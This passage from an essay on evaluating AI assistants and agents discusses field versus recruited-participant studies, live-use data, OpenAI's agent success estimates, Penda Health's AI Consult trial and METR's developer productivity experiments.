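In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business-process software. As Alekseev and Strobel describe it, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 followed the workers' conversations with customers and suggested replies and technical documents. Workers could ignore the suggestions. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more issues an hour, and the less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most. The system is better described as an assistant than an AI agent, because the worker took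 every action.

The workers were plainly end-users. Their employer had given them the tool for their ordinary work, and real customers received the replies.

Alekseev and Strobel class the study as a "natural AI experiment", their term for research on an AI that someone built for purposes beyond the study and that people use in its normal setting. They add that natural AI experiments are also natural field experiments, but in List's scheme this study is a natural experiment, an analysis of differences that the researchers did not create. The company introduced the assistant to its staff in stages, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond mainly compared workers who already had it with workers who did not have it yet. They did not randomly choose who got it first, so they need to argue that the early and late groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Random assignment, as in a natural field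 experiment, would have made that argument unnecessary.

#### Professionals at Procter and Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025), which has "field experiment" in its subtitle, reports a study of 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter and Gamble. They spent a one-day virtual workshop developing product ideas, either alone or in pairs that combined a commercial and a technical specialist. Some of the individuals and some of the pairs had a generative AI tool. Individuals with AI produced proposals of about the same quality as pairs without it.

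The professionals worked on real needs of their own business units, but they did so that day because the researchers and the company had organised a workshop. The main outcome was the score that evaluators gave each proposal, rather than a product brought to market. This is a framed field experiment with recruited participants, and it is much closer to the professionals' real jobs than the consulting study was. For an employer, the results are better evidence of what staff can do with AI in a day than of how often they would choose to use it in their normal work.

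#### People who made advertisements with AI agents

Ju and Aral also refer to field experiments in the subtitle of their 2025 paper, *Collaborating with AI Agents*. They randomly paired more than 2,000 participants with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair made advertisements for a think tank on a platform the researchers had built, where partners could exchange messages and edit the same text and images. The participants made more than 11,000 advertisements, and the researchers then ran a selection of them in a real social media campaign, where they appeared about five million times.

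The people who worked with the agents were recruited participants. They made advertisements that the think tank wanted, and would have had none to make without the study. By contrast, the people who saw the campaign were using social media for their own reasons and could choose whether to click on the advertisements.

The paper therefore contains two types of experiment. For the audience, it resembles a natural field experiment on advertisements. For the people who used the agents, it is closest to a framed experiment, because the product was real but the participants did not have to be marketing staff, the group an employer would want to know about. A click-through rate is a field result about the advertisements, while productivity per person is a result about recruited participants, even though both appear under the same subtitle.

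### Whether one label is enough

The six attributes can vary independently, which is a serious objection to sorting people into only two groups. List's taxonomy has three yes-or-no criteria, which allow eight combinations, and it names four of them. Applied strictly, it has no category for Ju and Aral's participants, who did a real task but did not come from the group of interest. Six yes-or-no attributes allow 64 combinations, although some make little sense, such as being paid to take part in a study without knowing about it.

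The label "recruited participant" covers both Procter and Gamble's professionals and strangers from Prolific, though an employer would reasonably trust the professionals' results more. End-users vary just as much. An applicant who hung up on the voice agent risked losing the chance of a job, whereas a support worker could ignore a bad suggestion and carry on.

Specialists in experiments concede much of this. Coppock and Green (2015) accept that the line between laboratory and field is sometimes blurry, but find that the two typically differ in their subjects and the context of the treatment. *Types of experiments* calls Harrison and List's scheme a spectrum rather than a precise taxonomy.

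Readers and reviewers still need a label. Without an agreed one, they will use each paper's own, and "field experiment" already covers both applicants who want a job and participants who make advertisements for someone else. List complains that economists often report estimates from laboratory, artefactual and natural experiments as if they measured the same thing, even though the designs answer different questions.

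Alekseev and Strobel classify studies largely by whether someone developed the AI exclusively for a research study. They admit that this crude test will misplace some papers, for example when a research team's algorithm later becomes a commercial product, but they accept these errors because the test is easy to apply. Because they sort studies by the AI and its setting, their labels can also obscure who took part and whether the participants' decisions had consequences. They call the study with freelance recruiters "stylised" because of its algorithm and the one with physicians "quasi-natural" because the hospital's system was meant for real use, although the people in both studies were professionals whose decisions affected nobody else.

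A yes-or-no label loses the least information when it answers a single question. Whether people were end-users depends only on why they were using the system. Whether a study was a natural field experiment also depends on random assignment, the setting and whether people knew they were being studied, so a "no" could mean several things. The workers in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study were clearly end-users, but the study was not a natural field experiment, for reasons unrelated to the workers.

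The remaining attributes fit in a sentence next to the label. For example, "Recruited participants: 776 employees, one day, problems from their own business units" is short enough for an abstract, and an employer could learn more from it than from the label "field experiment".

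## Whether the evaluation itself was done on live use

A company can run an agent for thousands of customers and still evaluate it outside live use. Its engineers may report a benchmark score, compare the agent's decisions on past cases with those of the staff, or hire experts to grade its answers to invented questions. Engineers can repeat these tests after every change, and no customer suffers from a mistake. But a buyer can't learn from the results what happened when customers used the agent.

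*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers that proposed or applied ways to evaluate agents. Technical measures, such as accuracy and speed, appeared in 83% of the papers, human-centred measures, such as trust and ease of use, in 30%, and any measurement over time in 5%. The percentages are rough. The review also reports human-centred measures in 57% of industry papers and 34% of academic ones, and they can't both exceed the overall 30% unless some papers belonged to neither group.

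The 83% also doesn't tell us how many papers avoided live use, because a success rate is a technical measure and a shop can calculate one from its own customers' conversations. The 5% is probably a better guide to how many papers studied live use, since people who study it usually follow it for weeks or months.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues describe DoctorBot, a self-diagnosis chatbot in China with more than 16,000 users, as a warning about test scores. It had scored well in tests but struggled with uses outside its training. They chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often systems that test well do poorly in use.

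### Live use and old records

Live-use data are the logs, outcomes and ratings that end-users produce in a field deployment. For the refund agent, they include its conversations with customers, the refunds it paid and any star ratings customers gave it.

Historical field data also come from real people with real problems, but those people never dealt with the agent being evaluated. When the shop replays 500 old requests that employees settled, the researchers can see whether the agent would have made the same decisions as the employees (who may have been wrong), but not how the customers would have responded. This is a particular problem in longer conversations, because the agent may ask a question that the employee never asked, and the old record contains no answer.

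It doesn't matter when the researchers do the analysis. What matters is whether an end-user could act on the agent's output at the time.

| What the researchers measured | Live-use data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions on requests that employees settled last year (a reviewer might code this "retrospective field data") | No | The customers never saw the agent's replies |
| The agent's decisions on today's requests, with its output hidden while employees answer ("shadow mode") | No | The requests are current, but nobody uses the output |
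| The agent's own conversations with customers, analysed a year later | Yes | The customers responded to the agent |
| Hired experts' grades for answers to invented questions | No | No end-user asked the questions |
| Hired experts' grades for the agent's conversations with customers | Yes | The experts are judging live use, although customers might judge it differently |

### Usage logs and OpenAI's estimates

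Researchers can learn from usage logs how often people use an agent, what they ask it to do, and when they step in or stop, but they can rarely learn whether the agent's work was correct.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) uses logs to estimate how often coding agents finish the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. These estimates describe live use because the researchers are end-users handing over their own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

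These tasks had no answer key. For an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used an AI system, which it called an "agentic classifier", to judge whether each task had succeeded. The charts left out tasks whose outcome the classifier found uncertain, which can distort the success rate. For example, if the classifier can judge 80 of 100 tasks and finds that 40 succeeded, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 60%, if they all succeeded.

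OpenAI updated its methodology for the November comparison, so readers shouldn't combine the September and November results into one trend. The two reports also treat human help differently. The September report counts a task as a success even if a person intervened, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention.

Another difficulty is that researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and EconoTimes reports OpenAI's own caution that these choices may have changed. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. At those rates, agents given one monitoring task for every three serving tasks would succeed 38.5% of the time. If the ratio were reversed, they would succeed 65.5% of the time, a rise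 of 27 points without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI reported a rise of 23 points for two-to-four-hour tasks, so a change in the mix of tasks could be large enough to explain it, though this calculation doesn't show that it does.

Activity is easier to measure than success but is weaker evidence of it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, counting eight hours of running time as a workday, and notes that running time is a poor indicator of quality. An agent that runs for six hours and fails raises this average more than one that succeeds in ten minutes.

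METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided the problem of changing tasks by giving every participant the same one in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A change in delegation can't explain this difference, but METR chose the task, so the result may not apply to the work that researchers would choose to delegate. OpenAI's estimates do reflect the work researchers chose to delegate, but changes in delegation could affect them.

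### User ratings

Ratings can show how satisfied respondents were, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the agent did its job. A customer can judge whether a refund agent was polite and issued the refund, but usually not whether it followed the shop's policy, so a customer who received a refund by mistake may well rate the agent highly.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. A frustrated customer might close the chat without leaving a rating, or might be more likely than others to leave one, so researchers can't assume that the ratings are too high or too low. They should at least report how many people they asked and how many answered.

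Employee surveys raise another problem when the questions are hypothetical. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI. This suggests that staff value the agents highly, but no one had to make the trade. In interviews, researchers also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". A single satisfaction score would not show that people can want to keep a tool and still find much of its output poor.

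### Before-and-after comparisons and staged rollouts

To learn whether an agent improved anything, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without it. The simplest estimate is what happened before the launch. This works only if nothing else that affects the outcome was changing.

Suppose the shop tracks the share of refund requests it settles within a day. The share is 60% in January, 64% in February and 68% in March. The agent starts work in April, and the share is 70% that month, 71% in May and 72% in June. Before the agent started, the share was growing by four points a month. Had that continued, it would have reached 72%, 76% and 80%, an average of 76%. The actual average was 71%, so by that comparison the agent lowered the share by five points. Comparing only the averages before and after it started, 64% and 71%, suggests instead that it added seven points.

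*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) uses a similar hypothetical case to explain an interrupted time series, which compares results after a launch with a projection of the earlier trend. The projection can also be wrong, since three months are too few to establish a trend and no shop can gain four points a month forever. But reporting the monthly figures, rather than only two averages, at least lets readers question the projection.

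In 2019 and 2020, Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, introduced software that reminded clinicians of guidelines for common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) write in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to the guidelines "rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%" within 12 months. The software may have helped a great deal, but these percentages don't show how much, because Penda's clinics may already have been above the national baseline and Penda was running other quality programmes at the time.

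In a staged rollout, like the one Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied among customer-support staff, researchers can compare people who have the system with people still waiting for it. Suppose the shop's first team improves from 64% to 71% after getting the agent, while a second team without it goes from 62% to 66%. The estimated effect is (71 − 64) − (66 − 62), or three points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The teams can start from different levels, but researchers must assume that both would have improved by the same amount without the agent.

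That assumption is doubtful if managers gave the agent first to the most enthusiastic team, or to one that was already struggling. The rollout can also change the waiting team's work. If the shop sends easy requests to the agent and hard ones to the waiting team, that team's results will fall and the agent will look better than it is.

### A randomised comparison in Nairobi

In an A/B test, researchers randomly assign users to get the system or not, which lets them estimate the average effect of access for those users at that time.

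Penda tested AI Consult in live use. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' entries in the electronic medical record. When a clinician moved on from a field such as the diagnosis, it showed green for no concern, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but didn't have to follow it. AI Consult is an assistant rather than an agent, but researchers could test an agent the same way.

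From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the start, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues measured the results on the clinicians' visits with their own patients, so the results come from live use. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

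Clinic records have no answer key either, so the researchers asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The physicians didn't know about the study or which clinicians had AI Consult. A grade of one or two out of five counted as an error.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided | Approximate error rate, without → with |
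|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% → 19% |
| Investigations (tests) | 10% | 27.8 | 36% → 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% → 48% |

The rates in the last column follow from the other two columns. Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the original rate, the original rate was about 35%. The tool therefore seems to have prevented a worthwhile number of errors, though most errors still occurred.

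Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the group with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 38.5% of patients in each group responded. The study is good evidence that clinicians' records contained fewer errors, but it doesn't establish that more patients recovered.

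Some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. The physicians saw only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult raised alerts about missing information such as vital signs. A clinician who had always taken patients' temperatures but seldom recorded them would appear to make fewer errors once the alerts prompted them to do so. This would matter most for history-taking, where errors fell the most.

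Penda changed the tool, AI Consult, while the study was running. In the first month, its staff adjusted the alerts and fixed a delay that had not shown up in testing because it occurred only when many clinicians used the system at once. During that month, clinicians with the tool left serious alerts unresolved only slightly less often than clinicians without it. Penda could compare the two groups because AI Consult ran in shadow mode for the second group.

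From March, managers and colleagues coached the clinicians who had AI Consult. Penda also told each of these clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The tool's effect then grew. The results therefore reflect both the tool and a determined effort to get clinicians to use it, and a clinic that only installed the software might see a smaller benefit. Random assignment can't separate the two effects, because only the group with the tool received the coaching.

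The study was smaller than the number of visits suggests, because it randomly assigned 106 clinicians rather than 40,000 patients. A few unusually careful clinicians in one group could therefore affect the comparison. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side. If those with the tool passed on what they had learned, the study would underestimate the tool's effect.

Korom and colleagues project that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda. At one error prevented per 18.1 visits, this requires about 400,000 visits a year, close to Penda's total at the rate recorded during the study. But about 40% of those visits were ineligible for the study, many because clinicians don't normally write detailed notes for them. Counting only eligible visits lowers the projection to about 13,000.

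OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. The physicians graded visits without knowing which group they came from, which gives some protection against bias. GPT-4.1's grades of study visits were more favourable than the physicians', showing a 22% reduction in treatment errors rather than 13%, and a 19% reduction in diagnostic errors rather than 16%. This difference is a reason for caution about success rates that depend on an AI classifier, including OpenAI's estimates for its own agents.

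### Deployment is not evidence of benefit

An organisation can deploy a system that does no good because it believed a benchmark score, wanted to look modern or never checked. Wilder and Zhou argue that researchers in AI for social impact, who often work with charities and public agencies, give too much credit for deployment and examine its results too little. If deployment alone earns a publication, researchers have an incentive to "toss ML models over the fence" and leave before the problems appear. Deployment also depends partly on luck, since in some sensitive fields a few executives decide whether a project goes ahead.

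Their requirements differ for three kinds of deployment. A pilot shows whether a system is feasible and acceptable to the people involved, and what obstacles it faces. Authors should call it a pilot and limit their main claims to those matters. In return, reviewers should not expect the rigour of a full trial. To claim that the pilot improved outcomes, authors need a design that can support the claim.

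For randomised trials, Wilder and Zhou want researchers to register their plans before collecting data, calculate the smallest effect the trial could detect, and decide in advance how to look for differences between groups of users. Researchers should randomise whole hospitals or schools if they can't confine the system to particular people. They should also justify what they measure. For example, the refund agent's logs would make it easy to count conversations that ended without an employee, but that number also rises when customers give up.

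If a partner can't or won't randomise, authors should treat a before-and-after comparison as an observational study and report at least the trend before the launch and any change in the people served.

Strict demands could discourage organisations from reporting any results. Suppose a small shop wants to know whether a new refund agent raises the share of correct decisions from 80% to 85%. At the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it needs about 900 requests in each of two groups. At 20 requests a week, the trial would take roughly 90 weeks, and the shop would probably have replaced the agent by then. If reviewers accepted only trials that met this standard, published evidence would come mostly from companies with very many users.

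Wilder and Zhou don't include this objection among the alternative views they answer, but their rule for pilots largely deals with it. The shop could report that the agent handled 260 requests in three months, that employees corrected 31 of its decisions, and what went wrong in each. Other shops could learn from that report even if it didn't claim that refunds improved. The shop would still need a conference or journal willing to publish it, which is why Wilder and Zhou also ask reviewers to credit practical work that offers no new method.

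## How recruitment can change the results

A small shop that can't spend 90 weeks collecting refund requests could recruit people to test its agent and have results within days. Whether those results would carry over to its customers depends on three premises:

1. Recruited participants usually differ from end-users in who takes part, what task they do, what they stand to gain or lose, whether they know about a study, or how long they use the agent.
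2. These differences change what people do with the agent.
3. What people do with the agent affects the result that the researchers report.

A result from paid participants may not hold for customers if the two groups differ in a way that affects that result. Few people would dispute that the groups differ, but it is harder to show that the difference affects the result. Paid participants might write to a refund agent more politely than customers do, which would matter in a study of tone but perhaps not in a count of correct refunds. Even a relevant difference gives only a reason to doubt that a 90% success rate from paid participants applies to customers, not a reason to think the customers' rate is lower rather than higher.

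### Developers who would not give up AI

METR ran nearly the same experiment on software developers twice, and recruiting them was much harder the second time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment. The researchers recruited 16 developers through their professional networks and by contacting active contributors to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, from a project they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Most of those who used it chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

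Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

These developers were in some ways like end-users, because they chose their own tasks and submitted the finished code to their own projects. But only 44% had used Cursor before, so more than half could try a tool they might not otherwise have used, and random assignment determined when they could use it. Becker and colleagues considered whether people who rely heavily on AI had been less likely to join, but couldn't tell whether this had affected the result.

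Recruitment was an obvious problem by METR's second experiment. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, using data collected from August 2025. The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true time savings were probably larger. *Investigación*, a Spanish version of METR's research list that runs to late August 2026, includes no newer randomised comparison of developers working with and without AI.

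More developers than before said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. A few also left tasks unfinished when a coin flip assigned them to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks.

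Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, an average of 23%. If she submits the six and only one of the four, the average saving on the submitted tasks is about 11%. Even if the experiment estimated that figure perfectly, it would be only about half the average saving across all ten tasks.

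The developers keenest on AI stayed out of this study because joining meant giving up AI for half of their tasks. List's account of participation, in which people join a study when they expect to gain from it, might suggest the opposite, that volunteers would be unusually keen on the product. Considering what a study required people to give up can therefore help readers guess the direction of the bias.

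The size of the bias is unknown, since METR has no times for the tasks that developers kept back. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis from 2026, gives a rough estimate. It finds an overall speed-up of about 6%, which could be 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, though its author deliberately chose values that favour a large speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers, although METR thinks their higher expectations of AI mattered more.

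The change from 19% slower to 18% faster does not reliably measure how much AI tools improved over those months, because six of the original 16 developers did not return and those who did may have submitted different kinds of tasks. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it bases this largely on conversations with them.

### Assigned tasks and chosen tasks

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, in which every programmer had to build a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues cite the trial's headline result, a 56% speed-up, but object that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the model was trained on.

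The programmers, tools and code differed between the study that found a 56% speed-up and the one that found a 19% slowdown, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the assigned task alone. Both studies used recruited participants, so that fact would not have helped predict which one would find a speed-up.

End-users choose their own tasks with the agent in mind, so the agent's benefit can seem very different depending on which tasks researchers count. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) separates the effect of AI on the tasks people used to do, its effect on the tasks they do now, and its effect on the value of their work.

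Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, 36 on maintenance, where AI doesn't help, and 4 on prototypes, which AI lets her build ten times faster. The same work now takes her 36.4 hours, a saving of 9%. But because prototypes are quicker to build, she now spends 20 hours a week on them and 20 on maintenance. Without AI, this new mix would take 20 + 200 = 220 hours, so AI appears to have made her 5.5 times as productive. Neither figure measures her employer's gain, because nobody would have paid for 200 hours of prototypes. A study that assigns her original mix of tasks would find the 9% saving, while an analysis of her output in live use could find the 5.5-fold increase.

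### Patients who are not ill

Stakes are harder to study because researchers can't make people ill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) instead asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having symptoms. They recruited participants on Prolific between August and October 2024 and paid each £2.25.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios. Some were randomly assigned to get help from one of three language models. Others were assigned to a control group and could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as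 the National Health Service's.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
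| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models did far worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points when participants, rather than researchers, described the symptoms to it. The participants' own answers were less accurate than the conversations by at least another 31 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Participants also had trouble recognising good advice. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct.

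The study is strong evidence for the third premise, because the same models gave very different results depending on what people told them and did with the answers. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did not reproduce the effect. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on the ten scenarios showed no relationship to those of the human participants.

Real patients would not necessarily do as badly as the participants. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios left out the urgency and stress of having serious symptoms. Patients could do better because they can answer a question such as "Does it hurt when you bend your neck?" by bending their neck. Participants had only a written description, which deliberately included irrelevant details. Patients also have more reason to keep asking than participants, who earned £2.25 whatever the answer.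 But a frightened patient in pain might type one line and act on the first reply. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, perhaps because they weren't frightened, but the study had no real patients to compare them with.

The models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher when tested without users. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether people using the newer models would do better as a result.

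### Awareness and length of use

Some developers in METR's first experiment said they had used AI more than they normally would because they were in a study. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who reported overusing AI and those who didn't, so this change in behaviour may not have affected the result. But with only 16 developers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two groups.

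Paid participants may also hand their task to another AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites anecdotal evidence and earlier research that put language model use among survey participants at 5% to 35%. If a participant in a study of the refund agent did the same, the researchers would partly be testing one language model against another, which they had recruited people to avoid. A real customer might also ask a chatbot to write her complaint, but the shop's agent would have to handle that message in normal use.

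The evidence on length of use is mixed. Developers in METR's first experiment showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who had used it before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Clinicians at Penda Health, by contrast, benefited more from AI Consult after the first month, though coaching may explain this. An hour-long study can't show whether people will learn to use an agent well or soon abandon it.

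### One system, two kinds of study

The most direct test would be to study the same system with both groups. Two papers seem to do this, but neither does.

*ReviseMate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps researchers work through reviewers' comments on their papers. The tool, an assistant rather than an agent, uses language models to pick out individual comments, sort them and link them to passages in the paper. For a controlled study, the team recruited 31 people from a university community and randomly gave 16 of them the tool and 15 the plain text of the reviews. Everyone spent 45 minutes outlining revisions to the same paper, which they had not necessarily helped to write. Two experts, who didn't know who had used the tool, scored the outlines out of ten. Those made with the tool scored higher for completeness (5.88 against 4.53), accuracy (5.31 against 3.60)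 and organisation (4.88 against 3.73).

Xu and colleagues then ran what they call a field deployment, in which six people used the tool on their own computers to work through reviews of their own papers. All six came from the controlled study and received $30, so they were still recruited participants. Their task was also only partly live, because some were first authors who hadn't looked at their reviews for more than three months and the others were second authors who hadn't read theirs yet.

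Comparing the two studies can't show the effect of changing the task, because the tool changed too. After the controlled study, Xu and colleagues let users move more freely between the tool's features and limited the number of passages it linked to each comment. In the field deployment, they interviewed the six participants but collected no scores for their outlines. Six favourable interviews without a comparison group are weak evidence for the abstract's claim that the deployment "further validated the effectiveness" of the tool. People who agree to come back may also be the ones who liked the tool.

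The interviews are more useful for showing what the assigned task left out. Three of the six interviewees brought up co-authors, because in practice authors discuss the reviews with each other before deciding what to change. The 31 people in the assigned task could not do this because each worked alone on someone else's paper.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compare an automated evaluation of their agent, MyScholarQA, with one involving people. The agent infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, suggests ways to tailor its answer to a question, and then writes a report. In the automated evaluation, sets of published papers stood in for users and a language model graded the output. MyScholarQA's reports beat those of every rival system on three of five measures.

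Balepur and colleagues then held 90-minute interviews with 21 computer science researchers as they used the agent. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. From the remaining 27%, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common faults that the automated measures had missed, such as profiles that overstated a person's expertise and suggestions that would have made a report too narrow. They also asked four language models to predict whether a participant would be satisfied with a given piece of output, and none did better than always guessing the more common answer.

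Balepur and colleagues argue in their paper's subtitle that evaluation "Needs Real Users", and their 21 participants were more realistic than a set of papers. The participants brought their own questions, and 19 already used OpenAI's similar product. But the researchers had hired them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, at $30 to $40 an hour. The study therefore shows what recruited people notice that a simulation misses, but not whether end-users would notice other things.

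Results could well be different with end-users than with recruited participants. Participants spent about 45 minutes checking what the agent had inferred about them, and one spent the entire interview on it. Someone with a deadline would probably skip this check, so faults in the inferences might bother end-users less, unless they made the report worse. End-users would also find out later whether a report had saved them any time, which participants could only predict. Balepur and colleagues recommend longer studies because people need time to learn what the agent can do. One participant avoided the more complex suggestions until they felt that the agent "understood the basics".

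### What a better laboratory study can repair

Researchers can narrow some of these gaps without waiting for a deployment. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, Haduong (2025) argues that people behave more realistically when a task absorbs them and they want to do it for its own sake. Simple changes to the setting, subject or incentives can help.

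To study teams of more than two people working with AI, Haduong built software that generates tower defence games, in which players share limited resources to hold off attackers. The game is fun, which gives players a reason to try hard. For a study of the risks of AI assistants, Haduong chose questions about written procedures, where the consequences of a wrong answer are easy to picture, and recruited evaluators who knew such documents. Another part of the thesis examines how performance pressure, which is common at work but usually absent from laboratories, affects whether people take an AI's advice.

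These methods address motivation and stakes more than selection. Someone who badly wants to win a game is motivated by the game itself, and may take risks with a pretend resource that a manager would not take with a real budget.

Participants also need incentives similar to those of real customers. If the shop pays participants a bonus whenever the refund agent makes the correct decision, they will describe their invented problems as clearly and honestly as they can. Real customers want their money back, whether or not the policy entitles them to it. Letting participants keep part of any refund they obtain would give them a reason to argue, exaggerate and try again, which is much closer to what the agent will face on the website.

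Participants' awareness of being studied is harder to avoid, because researchers can't enrol people without telling them. Longer studies may help if participants gradually stop thinking about being observed, but they also take more of people's time, which narrows the group willing to join.

### What recruited studies can do that live use can't

None of this makes studies with recruited participants a poor substitute for studies of end-users. For some questions, they are the better choice.

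Recruiting people makes it easier to have a control group. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from engineers' live output how long their work would have taken without AI, but cautions that it had no comparison group working without AI. Without a control group, results can depend heavily on assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree.

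Asking end-users directly doesn't solve the problem. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered that developers in the 2025 experiment had believed they were faster when they were slower.

A study can have a control group without recruiting participants, as Penda Health and PSG Global Solutions showed by randomising within live use. Recruitment also doesn't guarantee a control group, as METR found when developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop developers from withholding particular tasks. But even fewer AI enthusiasts would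 then agree to join, and the experiment would need more developers to detect the same effect.

Researchers who write the tasks can also know the right answers and decide how often the AI gets them wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered factual questions that fewer than half of the people in an earlier test had answered correctly. The researchers showed them a balanced mix of correct and incorrect AI answers to see when they would accept a wrong one. Suppose the refund agent is wrong about the policy in 2% of conversations. A study of how employees respond to its mistakes would need about 5,000 live conversations to collect 100 mistakes, and someone would have to find them. A laboratory study could include 100 mistakes in 200 conversations, though employees who see the agent fail half the time may trust it less than they would at work.

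Rare and dangerous cases also strengthen the argument. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two participants sent a language model very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The researchers could recognise the second answer as a potentially fatal mistake because they knew the patient's diagnosis. Nobody was hurt, since the patient was imaginary. In the logs of a public chatbot, the second conversation might look like ordinary advice about a headache.

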